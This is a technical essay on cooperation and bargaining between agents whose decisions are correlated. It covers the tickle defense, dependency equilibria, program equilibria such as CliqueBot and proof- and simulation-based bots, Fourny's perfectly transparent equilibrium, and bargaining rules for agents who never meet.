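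The tickle defense doesn't rule out every link between A and B. In the example, A did a calculation and decided to defect because of it, and B may be doing the same calculation. The figures of 90 and 10 percent came from agents that hadn't done it, so A can infer little from them about a B that has. As Oesterheld points out, acting for a certain reason gives you no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason, though it can give you evidence about agents who are weighing it too.

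An agent can also lose this evidence by learning what the other has decided. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a player is about to post a C when a postal worker, who predicts replies almost perfectly, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will send D. Her own reply now hardly affects what she expects of the others, so she does better to send D. The same would be true if he had said everyone else would send C. But he tells every player his prediction, so nearly all of them send D and they all end up poorer.

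Oesterheld concludes that the players should resolve to send C before they hear the prediction, and keep to it whatever they hear. The example gives linked agents a reason to avoid information even if nobody would exploit them for having it. In the server example, B avoided looking because A might demand more from an agent that had looked. The player at the post office, by hearing the prediction, loses the evidence that made cooperation worthwhile.

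### Where symmetry stops helping

Suppose A and B want to meet, but A would rather meet in the north of the city and B in the south. Their payoffs, with A's first, are these:

| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes north** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes south** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose also that both are certain they follow the same rule. The rule "go where you prefer" sends A north and B south, and "go where the other prefers" sends A south and B north. Either way they miss each other. They can do better by randomizing. If each goes to its own favorite place with probability p, using its own coin or dice, they meet in the north with probability p(1 − p) and in the south with the same probability. A's expected payoff is then

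2p(1 − p) + 1p(1 − p) = 3p(1 − p),

and so is B's. This is highest when p is 1/2, at 0.75 each. Even the agent that gets its second choice of meeting place receives 1, so both would be better off if either of them reliably gave in.

Two agents with no link could get nearly as much, because the game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium in which each goes to its own favorite place with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of about 0.67. If both could instead see the same coin flip and went north on heads and south on tails, they would expect 1.5 each.

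Symmetry is more useful in the demand game because the split of 5 and 5 stays the same if the agents swap places. In the meeting game, swapping the agents turns a meeting in the north into a meeting in the south, so a rule that treats them alike can't select either one. A 50-50 lottery between the two meetings also stays the same, but the agents need a shared coin to carry it out.

They also need to interpret the coin in the same way. If the rule is "on heads, go where you prefer; on tails, go where the other prefers", they miss each other every time. They have to describe the places in terms that don't depend on who is speaking, such as "north" and "south". But if they have such terms, they could skip the coin and adopt "always go north" or "always go south", which brings back the dispute over which rule to use.

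Oesterheld adapts another of Hofstadter's games to show how much players can lose without a shared signal. Twenty players each receive a letter and may reply by telegram. If exactly five reply, each of the five wins a billion dollars. If all the players have to follow the same rule, their best option is to each reply with probability 1/4. They then succeed about 20 percent of the time, which gives each player a 5 percent chance of winning. Suppose the organizer has printed a different number from 1 to 20 on the back of each letter. Before looking, everyone could resolve to reply only if their number is between 1 and 5. They would then succeed every time, and each would have a 25 percent chance of winning, as long as they all chose the same five numbers.

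### Choosing while estimating the link

The calculations so far treat q and k as known before A decides. Treutlein argues that an agent can't cleanly separate estimating such values from deciding. To learn what it can infer about B's choice from its own, A has to work out what a similar but not identical procedure would do in a similar but not identical position, while B is trying to work out the same thing about A. Treutlein concludes that A already has to make choices while it infers these probabilities.

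The regress in the demand game is an example. B's likely response to a demand of 9 depends on whether B expects A to back down if B refuses. So A can't estimate the probability that B will ask for 1 until it has decided how it would respond to B, but it wanted that probability to help it decide.

According to Treutlein, an agent's commitment to respond to its opponent's actions in a certain way can affect what the agent should infer about those actions. Treutlein cites Kokotajlo's essay on commitment races and Alex Mennen's 2018 essay *When wishful thinking works* for this point.

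A hopeful belief can come true because both agents hold it. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is sure that the other will make the same choice. Both cooperate, as they expected. Now suppose each is sure that the other will defect no matter what. Both defect, and again nothing contradicts their beliefs. Since neither cooperates, they never find out whether the other would have defected anyway.

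Treutlein sees no principled distinction between relying on similarity and acausal trade, in which agents that can't interact negotiate by simulating each other. Both require an agent to form beliefs about what others will choose given its own choice, so relying on similarity doesn't, in his view, avoid the complications of acausal trade. He thinks people should still make their best guess. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's report, connected this problem to his own doubts about whether the theory has practical implications for humans. Treutlein leaves open whether anyone can rigorously justify inferring that others will probably choose the Nash bargaining solution if you do.

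A designer could avoid the difficulty by giving the agent a fixed value of q or k. But this would settle part of the bargaining question in advance, because that value determines which of the opponent's possible responses the agent takes for granted.

### Near copies that run different programs

Updateless decision theory has a causal version and an evidential one, and the right choice for an agent facing a near copy can depend on which it uses. In the causal version, A considers what would happen if its own computation had a different output. If B runs exactly the same computation, B's output would change too. But real agents have limited time and memory, so they can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and A and B will probably do this in different ways. Their computations would then differ, so changing A's output wouldn't change B's, and under the causal version A should defect.

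This is a reason to use ordinary conditional probabilities instead. Suppose each agent's approximation has a 0.9 chance of giving the same answer as the ideal theory, and their errors are independent. If A thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, it should expect B to make the same choice as it does with probability 0.82. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, A then cooperates on the evidential version, and it would do so as long as each approximation is right at least about 83 percent of the time. A small difference between the programs weakens the link slightly, whereas on the causal version it would remove the link.

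However, these figures are the same as in the example of the generous and guarded designs, with the ideal theory's answer in place of the design, and the tickle defense applies here too. If A learns what the ideal theory recommends, its own choice is no longer evidence about B's errors, and A loses this reason to cooperate unless the agents' reasoning is linked in some other way.

Supporters of the causal version can reply that two agents that approximate the theory on hard problems might still follow it exactly on easy ones, and that the Prisoner's Dilemma may be easy enough. They can also argue that the causal diagram is only a practical tool, so a modeler could treat two very similar programs as one computation. Neither reply helps much if the agents are bargaining over something complicated and have very different resources. The evidential version does not guarantee cooperation in that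 case either. If the agents developed their methods from different starting principles, and not by simplifying a common ideal, their choices might be only weakly correlated.

### Whether capable agents would come to reason alike

Some people expect capable agents' decisions to be strongly linked because good reasoners should converge on the best way to reason. Each agent would then realize that if it makes a fair demand, so will the other. DiGiovanni accepts that arbitrarily capable agents may well converge on the same methods for many kinds of problem, but finds this implausible for bargaining.

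Part of his objection is that agents may face important bargaining decisions before they are anywhere near that capable, especially if they are racing to commit. The best bargaining method also depends on the opponents. An agent that has mostly met opponents who give in will have learned to bargain differently from one that has mostly met opponents who hold firm, even if both are highly capable and neither has misread its own experience.

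DiGiovanni also distinguishes a decision theory from a decision procedure. Two agents can use the same theory but model the problem differently, pay attention to different evidence about each other, or estimate probabilities using different shortcuts. In the lopsided demand game, A and B might be so alike that each is certain that if it chooses an impartial rule, the other will too. If A then thinks of equal gains and B of equal shares, their demands still clash, because the link between their decisions covers whether to use an impartial rule but not which one.

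Human experts haven't agreed even on a decision theory. Oesterheld cites Bourget and Chalmers's survey of professional philosophers, published in 2014, in which about 30 percent took both boxes in Newcomb's Problem and about 20 percent took one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. This is weak evidence about agents much more capable than people, but it shows that good reasoners can study the same arguments for a long time without agreeing.

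If agents that take account of links became richer than those that don't, competition might produce convergence even where argument doesn't. But a causal theorist can often get the same benefits by planning ahead. Oesterheld imagines one who learns that she will play the twenty-player game tomorrow against copies of herself that will be made tonight. She should commit today to sending C, because this will cause the copies to send C as well. Her commitment wouldn't affect copies that already exist. DiGiovanni argues that causal theorists can make such commitments when doing so benefits them, so they needn't lose out to agents with other theories.

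Learning by trial and error may even push agents the other way. DiGiovanni cites an example from Garrabrant in which an evidential agent repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to predict and imitate it. The agent sometimes defects at random to see what happens. The opponent can't predict these random defections, so it cooperates and the agent gains. The agent therefore learns to defect more often, and the opponent predicts this and defects more often too. DiGiovanni also cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, under some assumptions, a common family of trial-and-error learning methods can settle only on policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.

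A commenter on DiGiovanni's post objected that agents could have good reasons to make fair demands without being strongly linked. They might read each other's code, or know from experience that most agents accept only a roughly fair division. DiGiovanni agreed that these are important possibilities, but pointed out that if A should lower its demand when it sees that B will refuse a high one, then B should equally lower its demand when it sees that A is committed to a high one.

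He added that an agent may have a reason to break the link. Suppose that in Chicken, A and B are similar enough that both would swerve and get 3 each. A considers deciding in some way that B won't mirror, and then daring. If B still swerves, A gets 4, but if B does the same as A, they crash and get nothing. If c is the probability that B also breaks away, given that A does, then A expects 4(1 − c), which is more than 3 if c is below 1/4.

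Oesterheld had considered a similar plan in his discussion of very large universes, where an agent would modify itself so that it could defect while the others cooperated. He thought this would fail because an agent whose choices are linked to those of the others should expect them to modify themselves too, and one whose choices aren't linked can defect without modifying itself. In terms of Chicken, Oesterheld is thinking of agents for whom c is high. DiGiovanni allows for agents that resemble each other when they choose between swerving and daring, but not when they consider breaking away, so a high q in ordinary games doesn't guarantee a high c.

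### Agents that estimate the link from experience

Most of these arguments take the degree of similarity between the agents as given. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that could infer it. In the standard theory, a learning agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. The agents in this paper also predict their own actions. Each has beliefs about whole "universes", which include the agent and everyone around it. If the universes it considers most likely contain agents that behave alike, its own action is evidence about what the others will do, and it takes this into account when it chooses. Such an agent cooperates with its twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

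These agents have some reason to expect similarity from the start. The paper's idealized agent gives higher prior probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe whose inhabitants share much of their program has a shorter description than one in which every program is different. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with this prior always expects some mutual information between its own policy and its environment, so learning about one would tell it something about the other. But the amount could be much too small to satisfy a condition like q above 5/7. Mutual information is also positive if B tends to do the opposite of what A does, so the designer would still have to find out how strong the link is and whether B tends to match A or do the opposite.

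The paper also addresses a version of the regress that Yudkowsky described. Bayesian learners are sure to reach accurate predictions if they start by giving the truth some probability, a condition called a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange for two agents that are learning about each other. Suppose A's list of hypotheses leaves out B's actual policy. Adding it may change A's own best policy to one that isn't on B's list, and adding A's new policy to B's list may in turn change B's policy. Meulemans and colleagues define a prediction method that lets agents reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same method, and they prove that it exists.

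They show that, given a grain of truth, their agents come close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. An embedded equilibrium, in which the policies are best given how similar the agents really are, requires further conditions. Both ideas draw on Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which every action played has the highest expected payoff conditional on playing it.

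The agents' predictions become accurate as they gain experience, and this can happen quickly if the truth is simple. But two agents that meet once to divide 10 units may have no shared experience to learn from. Even over a long history, agents only test their beliefs about things they do. Suppose A has demanded 9 and B has asked for 1 in every round. Each can predict the other perfectly, but B may still believe that A would insist on 9 if B asked for 5. As long as B keeps asking for 1, it can't find out whether that is true.

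## Listing the outcomes that linked choices can support

Other beliefs could sustain themselves in the same way as B's belief that A would insist on 9. If each agent believed that the other would insist on 5, an even split would be just as stable. A designer choosing an outcome to aim for needs to know how many outcomes such beliefs could support. In the demand game they can support every outcome, and programs that read each other's code do little to narrow the choice.

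### Dependency equilibria

The usual test for a Nash equilibrium holds B's action fixed while varying A's, so it can't represent linked choices. *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) studies an alternative that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 2003 to explain how cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be rational.

Let p(a, b) be the probability that A does a and B does b. Adding these up over all of B's actions gives p(a), the probability that A does a. If p(a) is above zero, the probability of b given a is p(b | a) = p(a, b) / p(a), and A's conditional expected payoff from a is

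V(a) = the sum over all b of p(b | a) × u(a, b),

where u(a, b) is A's payoff. B's conditional payoffs work the same way. The distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if every action that an agent takes with positive probability has the highest conditional expected payoff of all that agent's actions. An agent that might take either of two actions must therefore expect the same payoff from both.

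Treutlein interprets p as the agents' beliefs about one another, not as a lottery they carry out. He contrasts it with the older concept of a correlated equilibrium, which also allows choices to be correlated but requires that no agent can gain by deviating alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates would always gain by switching to defection alone, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

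The definition needs an addition for actions that have no chance of occurring. If both agents are certain to cooperate, the probability that B cooperates given that A defects is 0/0. Spohn's solution uses a sequence of distributions p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on that approaches p, and in which every action has positive probability. Each distribution pᵣ in the sequence gives a conditional payoff Vᵣ(a) for every action. Then p is a dependency equilibrium if at least one such sequence satisfies

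lim Vᵣ(a) ≥ lim Vᵣ(a′)

for each agent, each action a that has positive probability under p, and each alternative a′. The sequence supplies the missing beliefs about what the other agent would have done.

There are other ways to fill the gap. Meulemans and colleagues specify the missing conditional probabilities directly and prove that every dependency equilibrium defined this way corresponds to a version of their embedded equilibrium. Portakal and Windisch propose two further definitions. The choice of definition can affect which outcomes qualify. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that some Nash equilibria are not dependency equilibria under one slightly stricter definition.

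### Two games checked by hand

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, let p give mutual cooperation probability 1. Let each pᵣ in the sequence approaching p give mutual cooperation probability 1 − 1/r and mutual defection probability 1/r. Under pᵣ the two agents are sure to make the same choice, so an agent expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. These values are the same for every r, so they also hold in the limit, and mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

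A sequence in which A's rare defections came when B was cooperating would have failed, because A would then expect 3 from defecting. But the definition requires only one sequence that works. It doesn't require that sequence to match the actual link between the agents, which the designer was trying to estimate with q and k. Treutlein proves that if the agents' choices are independent throughout the sequence, the result is always a Nash equilibrium, so the outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria all depend on a link.

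In the meeting game, A gets 2 and B gets 1 if they meet in the north, the payoffs are reversed in the south, and both get 0 if they miss each other. To check that meeting in the north is a dependency equilibrium, let each agent independently stray to the south with probability 1/r. The conditional payoffs are:

- for A, 2(1 − 1/r) from going north and 1/r from going south;
- for B, 1 − 1/r from going north and 2/r from going south.

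As r grows, these values approach 2 and 0 for A, and 1 and 0 for B, so both agents do best by going north. Reversing the roles shows that meeting in the south is a dependency equilibrium too.

This time the agents' deviations must be unconnected. If they always deviated south together, B would expect 2 from going south and only 1 from going north, so the meeting in the north would fail the test. A's favorite outcome is therefore stable if B believes that A would go north regardless, and B's favorite is stable if A believes that B would go south regardless.

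A fair lottery between the two meetings is not stable, because A expects 2 when it goes north and only 1 when it goes south, yet A would still have to go south half the time. The agents can still use a shared coin if they see the result before choosing, because each result then leads to one of the two stable meetings.

The outcome in which the agents always miss each other passes the test. Suppose A always goes north and B always goes south. For the sequence, suppose that on the rare occasions when one of them deviates, the other does too. They miss each other again, so each expects 0 from either direction and has no reason to change. The meeting game has infinitely many dependency equilibria, including one for every number a from 0 to 1/3. In each of these, the agents meet in the north with probability a, meet in the south with probability a, each go to the other's favorite place with probability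 1/3 − a, and each go to their own favorite with probability 2/3 − a. Each agent then expects 3a from either direction. The symmetric Nash equilibrium, worth about 0.67 to each agent, is the case where a is 2/9.

Mathematicians have found the same contrast in general. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) points out that a game with typical payoffs has only finitely many Nash equilibria, whereas *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes the set of solutions to Spohn's equations as high-dimensional. Spohn warned that computing dependency equilibria "seems to be a messy business". The 2025 paper discusses intermediate concepts that use a graph to record which players' choices may depend on each other. These could narrow the set of solutions in larger groups, but two agents have no intermediate case because a graph of two players either connects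 them or doesn't.

### Spohn's folk theorem

A "folk theorem" shows that equilibria can produce almost any outcome that leaves nobody too badly off. The original folk theorems were about repeated games, in which players can punish each other later. Spohn proved one for two-player games, showing that any pair of actions that gives each agent at least as much as it gets in some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

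Treutlein extends this to any number of players and to games with private information. The extended result starts from a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's action is best given what it knows about itself and what it believes about the others. Any combination of definite actions that is at least as good as this equilibrium for every agent, whatever that agent's private information, is a dependency equilibrium.

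Suppose each agent believes that the others will do their part in the target outcome if it does its own, and will play the Nash equilibrium otherwise. An agent that departs from the target can then expect at most its Nash payoff, because no reply to the others' equilibrium play does better. The target gives it at least that much, so it has no reason to depart.

The proof produces these beliefs with a sequence that gives the target a probability close to 1 and the Nash equilibrium a probability of about 1/r. As r grows, an agent that takes its target action becomes almost certain that the others are playing the target. If it takes another action that occurs in the Nash equilibrium, the others must be playing the Nash equilibrium too. Some actions may occur in neither, so the sequence also includes cases in which one agent takes such an action while the others play their Nash strategies. These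 cases have a probability of about 1/r².

In the demand game with whole-number demands from 0 to 10, two demands of 10 form a Nash equilibrium in which both agents get nothing. No pair of demands gives either agent a negative payoff, so by the theorem all 121 pairs are dependency equilibria. They include pairs that the Nash test rules out, such as two demands of 4, which waste 2 units, and two demands of 6, which leave both agents with nothing.

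Treutlein's proof doesn't require the fallback to be a Nash equilibrium. For two agents, the target only has to give each one at least its minimax payoff, which is what an agent gets by responding as well as it can to the other's most harmful strategy. In Chicken with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent facing a driver who is sure to dare can still get 1 by swerving. Mutual swerving and both lopsided outcomes therefore qualify, and only the crash doesn't.

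The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing a gain, can therefore also be a dependency equilibrium, but so can the outcomes that competing rules would choose. Treutlein acknowledges that the concept hardly constrains the possibilities. He also considers it too restrictive to assume that all the agents share the same beliefs about how they will act, unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation aligns those beliefs. For example, if A expects the equilibrium in which A gets 9 and B expects the one in which B gets 9, both get nothing, even though each is following a dependency equilibrium.

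### Programs that read each other

Agents could rely less on beliefs if they could check each other's programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard model. Each player submits a program, which receives the other player's program as input and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Because a player's choice of program can cause the other side to act differently, even a causal decision theorist can see a reason to cooperate.

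Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. One of his examples, CliqueBot, cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium, because nobody can get more than 1 against a program that always defects.

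Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, restated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). With some restrictions that ensure the programs finish running, a program equilibrium can produce a given set of payoffs if and only if the players can produce those payoffs by acting independently, with or without randomizing, and each player gets at least its minimax payoff.

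The mechanism is easy to adapt to the demand game. Both players submit the following program, with the same number in place of x:

1. Compare the other program's text with this one.
2. If they are identical, demand x when playing as A and 10 − x when playing as B.
3. If they differ at all, demand 10.

A player who submits something else gets nothing, because the other program demands all 10 units. This makes the program an equilibrium for any x from 0 to 10. But if one player submits the version with x = 9 and the other the version with x = 5, both programs demand 10 and both players get nothing.

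Duclaux and colleagues say that company bylaws and government constitutions could also serve as the programs, as long as each side can inspect the other's. Two firms dividing a market might each adopt a bylaw that limits the firm to its agreed share only if the other firm's bylaws contain the matching limit. The bylaws could enforce a 90–10 division as well as an even one. In related work on conditional commitments, Ehud Kalai, Adam Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published a "commitment folk theorem" in 2010.

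Comparing texts makes cooperation fragile. Cooper and colleagues point out that if someone in another community writes a slightly different version of CliqueBot, the two versions will defect against each other even though they otherwise behave identically.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can be more tolerant if it checks what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. Mihály Bárász and colleagues developed this approach in a 2014 paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Like FairBot, it cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, but it limits its search to proofs up to a maximum length.

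When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each program can cooperate only after proving that the other does. Löb's theorem explains why both proof searches succeed despite this circularity. The argument is simplest for programs with no limit on proof length. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.

1. Suppose P has a proof. Each program will find it and learn that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate, and P will be true.
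2. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself. It therefore proves that if P has a proof, then P is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement. So P has a proof.
4. The programs find the proof and cooperate.

Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that this still works when the programs limit the length of their proofs, as long as the limit is high enough. If the proof system proves only truths, DupocBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so a player who replaces its copy with a defecting program gets 1 instead of 2.

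Let P be the statement that A demands x and B demands 10 − x. Suppose A's program demands x if it can prove that B will demand 10 − x, and B's program demands 10 − x if it can prove that A will demand x. Otherwise, each program demands 10. The same four steps lead to agreement on x, whether x is 5 or 9, but the designers still have to give the two programs matching values.

Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network.

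### Cooperation by simulation

Running such a program may be easier than proving things about it, but A could simulate B simulating A, and so on without end. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs play each other, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another, and each level above it copies that choice. If ε is 0.1, this takes nine simulations on average.

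A program that always defects can exploit the small chance of immediate cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. When ε is below 1/2, this is less than the 2 it could get by cooperating.

Oesterheld's program supports only some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, and it doesn't generalize well to three players, because when each program simulates two others, new simulations can start faster than old ones finish. In Cooper and colleagues' approach, each program first draws a random number that serves as its round in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates the others with inputs that put them at earlier rounds, so the chain has to end. The program can check what everyone did in those rounds and punish anyone who deviated.

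If all the programs have access to the same random numbers, this method supports every achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets more than its minimax payoff. Shared random numbers also make more payoffs achievable, such as the 1.5 each that a shared coin allows in the meeting game.

Without shared randomness, simulation supports fewer outcomes, because programs may fail to detect a deviation. Consider a game in which player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 can be greedy and keep it all or be fair and return $4. Both players do better when player 1 sends the money and player 2 is fair than when player 1 keeps it. Suppose player 2's program is greedy with probability g, and player 1 sends the money only if a single simulation shows a fair response. Player 2's expected payoff is (1 − g)(2 + 4g), which rises from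 $2 when g is 0 to $2.25 when g is 1/4, so player 2 gains by being greedy occasionally. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is highest when g is 0. Cooper and colleagues use this game to show that taking several samples can support outcomes that their standard program can't.

They also prove that no simulation-based method can recover the whole folk theorem without shared randomness. In their example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The others can hold a defector to 9 by hiring lawyers, but only if both do. One pirate can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4 in a way that the other programs can't reliably detect. Each of them detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, and because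 their random numbers are independent, one may detect it when the other doesn't. The pirate then averages at least about 10.7, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for the standard program. A more general version of the argument covers every simulation-based program that meets a mild condition on termination.

The gaps in the folk theorem don't help much in the demand game. A program can simulate its opponent and check whether the opponent demands at most 10 − x, but someone still has to choose x.

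### Enforcement and fairness

In an online discussion of proof-based programs, one participant argued that enforcement and fairness are separate problems, and complained that people kept moving old ideas from one enforcement method to another and hoping that fairness would magically appear. A designer can take any accepted rule for finding a fair outcome and write a program that tries to reach that outcome by mutual proof and punishes the other player if it can't. The method works equally well with any such rule, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

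Another participant hoped to avoid choosing a rule by designing a program that maximized its own payoff. In the demand game, this program would demand 5 against a copy of itself. Against a program that always demanded 9, it would demand 1, since that is the best reply. The first participant pointed out that two copies of the program are not a program equilibrium, because either player could replace its copy with "always demand 9" and get 9 units instead of 5.

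The designer can prevent this by making the program refuse to yield to a demand of 9, but must then decide which demands to refuse. The second participant wasn't convinced that yielding was always a mistake. If someone submitted "always demand 9" because they had predicted that the agent would yield, an agent following a good decision theory should refuse for that reason. But if that program was there for unrelated reasons, the agent would lose 1 unit by refusing and achieve nothing. The participant couldn't turn this distinction into a formal argument.

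The first participant also suggested that some games have no determinate answer because they leave out facts that would decide the outcome in real life. In one standard model of bargaining by alternating offers, for example, the division depends on how impatient each side is. A description of the demand game that includes only the 10 units and the rule about clashes leaves out such facts.

### Fourny's attempt at a unique answer

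Hofstadter's superrationality does select an outcome in symmetric games, namely the best one in which all players take the same action. *Superrational types* (2018) restricts the idea to these games because in others, actions with the same name can lead to results that the players value very differently. The restriction also guarantees that a superrational outcome exists.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, tries to extend superrationality to asymmetric games. He assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that this would still be true if any of them had chosen differently. He also assumes that they don't randomize and that no player is indifferent between two outcomes. His Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium is whatever outcome remains after the following procedure:

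1. For each action, find the worst payoff it could give the player who takes it. The highest of these is the payoff that the player can guarantee.
2. Remove every outcome that gives either player less than its guaranteed payoff.
3. Recalculate the guarantees using only the outcomes that remain, and ignore any action that has none left.
4. Repeat until nothing more can be removed.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so the first round removes the two outcomes in which a lone cooperator gets 0. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees 2 and defecting guarantees only 1, so the second round removes mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation.

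The procedure can also improve on a Nash equilibrium in an asymmetric game. In one of Fourny's examples, A chooses a row and B chooses a column:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is bottom right, which gives A 5 and B 6. In the first round, A can guarantee 5 by choosing the bottom row and B can guarantee 3 by choosing the right column. Only top left, bottom center and bottom right give both players at least that much. In the second round, A can guarantee 6 by choosing the top row, because top left is its only remaining outcome, and B can likewise guarantee 8 by choosing the left column. Only top left meets both guarantees, and both players do better there than in the Nash equilibrium.

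Fourny proves that this kind of equilibrium is unique if it exists. As long as at least two outcomes remain, some player's guarantee is higher than that player's payoff in one of them, so the next round removes at least one outcome. The equilibrium is also efficient. If another outcome were better for both players, it would have met every guarantee that the equilibrium met and survived too, so the equilibrium would not be unique.

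But the procedure may remove every outcome, as it does in the demand game with possible demands of 1, 5 and 9. This game contains ties, which Fourny suggests breaking with tiny changes to the payoffs. Each agent can guarantee about 1 by asking for 1, so the first round removes all the clashes. A demand of 9 now seems safe, because the only remaining outcome in which A demands 9 is the one in which B asks for 1. A's guarantee rises to about 9, and so does B's. No outcome gives both of them 9, so the second round removes everything that is left, including the even split that superrationality would have selected. The lopsided version, in which A gets 3 after a clash, also has no equilibrium.

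Fourny reports that about 9 million of some 12 million three-by-three games he examined had an equilibrium. This doesn't show that the method would succeed in three-quarters of bargaining problems, because the sample was not limited to games in which the players disagree about which efficient outcome is best. In the demand game, this disagreement makes the agents' guarantees incompatible.

Even where an equilibrium exists, an agent may have reason to reject it. Fourny suggests that players stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium could sign a contract to act as if they predicted each other perfectly. But his equilibrium sometimes gives one player more than the Nash equilibrium and the other less, and the player who would lose has no reason to sign. The procedure also uses only each player's ranking of the outcomes, so raising A's best payoff from 8 to 8,000 in the table wouldn't change the result,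 even though A would then gain far more from bottom center than B would lose.

A later paper, *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), extends the approach to games that unfold over time with imperfect information. It compares the result with a proposal by Richard Shiffrin and colleagues in which two players start from a standard equilibrium and look for changes that benefit both, reconsidering outcomes they had set aside.

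Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass take a more cautious approach, which Fourny also discusses. They allow one player's choice to depend on the other's but don't assume perfect prediction. They rule out an action only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other action. In the three-demand game, asking for 1 always yields 1, while asking for 5 or 9 could yield nothing, so this test rules out no demands and all nine pairs remain possible, whereas Fourny's procedure leaves none.

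## Choosing a division with a bargaining rule

Nine possible answers don't tell a designer which division to choose. Economists use bargaining rules to select one. A bargaining rule takes the set of payoffs that the agents could reach and the disagreement point, and returns a single outcome. In the lopsided demand game, where A gets 3 units after a clash and B gets nothing, the Nash bargaining solution gives 6.5 to A and 3.5 to B.

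Economists mostly had negotiators in mind when they argued for these rules. A designer therefore has to ask which of their arguments still hold when nobody makes or rejects offers. For now, we assume both agents know the disagreement point.

### Agents who never meet

Researchers have worked on this question most fully for agents who can't interact at all. Oesterheld's 2017 paper on multiverse-wide cooperation is about agents who reason alike but want different things, and who live too far apart in the universe to affect one another. If their decisions are linked, all of them could gain by each spending some resources on the others' goals, because the first units spent on a neglected goal often achieve more than the last units spent on a favorite one. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

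Treutlein wrote the first formal bargaining model of this kind of cooperation. He acknowledges that the agents never actually bargain, but they still have to settle on a compromise. He also thinks that if a bargaining rule follows from plausible principles, similar agents elsewhere might arrive at it too.

His main example, based on one by Stuart Armstrong, has two agents. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either agent's goal. Every unit spent on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Bob's returns diminish, so that if one of them spends s units on his goal, he gets √(2s) from it. The first half unit is worth 1 to him, and it takes another one and a half units to add 1 more. If Alice spends A units and Bob spends B units on Alice's goal, then

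- Alice gets A + B;
- Bob gets √(2(10 − A)) + √(2(5 − B)).

If Alice and Bob each pursue only their own goal, she gets 10 and he gets √10, or about 3.16. This outcome, the disagreement point, is wasteful because Bob gains little from his own fifth unit but would gain a lot from Alice's first. If each spent 2 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, she would get 11 and he would get 4.

On the part of the Pareto frontier that matters here, Alice and Bob spend equal amounts on Bob's goal. If Bob gets v, Alice gets 15 − v²/4. The remaining question is which v to choose.

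### Adding up the payoffs

The simplest rule is to maximize the sum of the payoffs. The sum is highest when v is 2, which gives Alice 14 and Bob 2. Bob would get 3.16 on his own, so he has no reason to take part.

The sum also depends on the units used for each agent's payoffs, and agents who have never communicated can't have agreed on units. Doubling all of Bob's payoffs wouldn't change the preferences they represent, but the rule would then choose the outcome that gives Alice 11 and Bob 4 in the original units.

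Even so, an agent that wants a compromise to respect every unanimous preference must maximize some weighted sum of everyone's utilities, according to a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Treutlein proves that the agents must also all use the same weights to avoid missing some of the gains, provided that their payoffs add up across agents and their individual frontiers are smooth.

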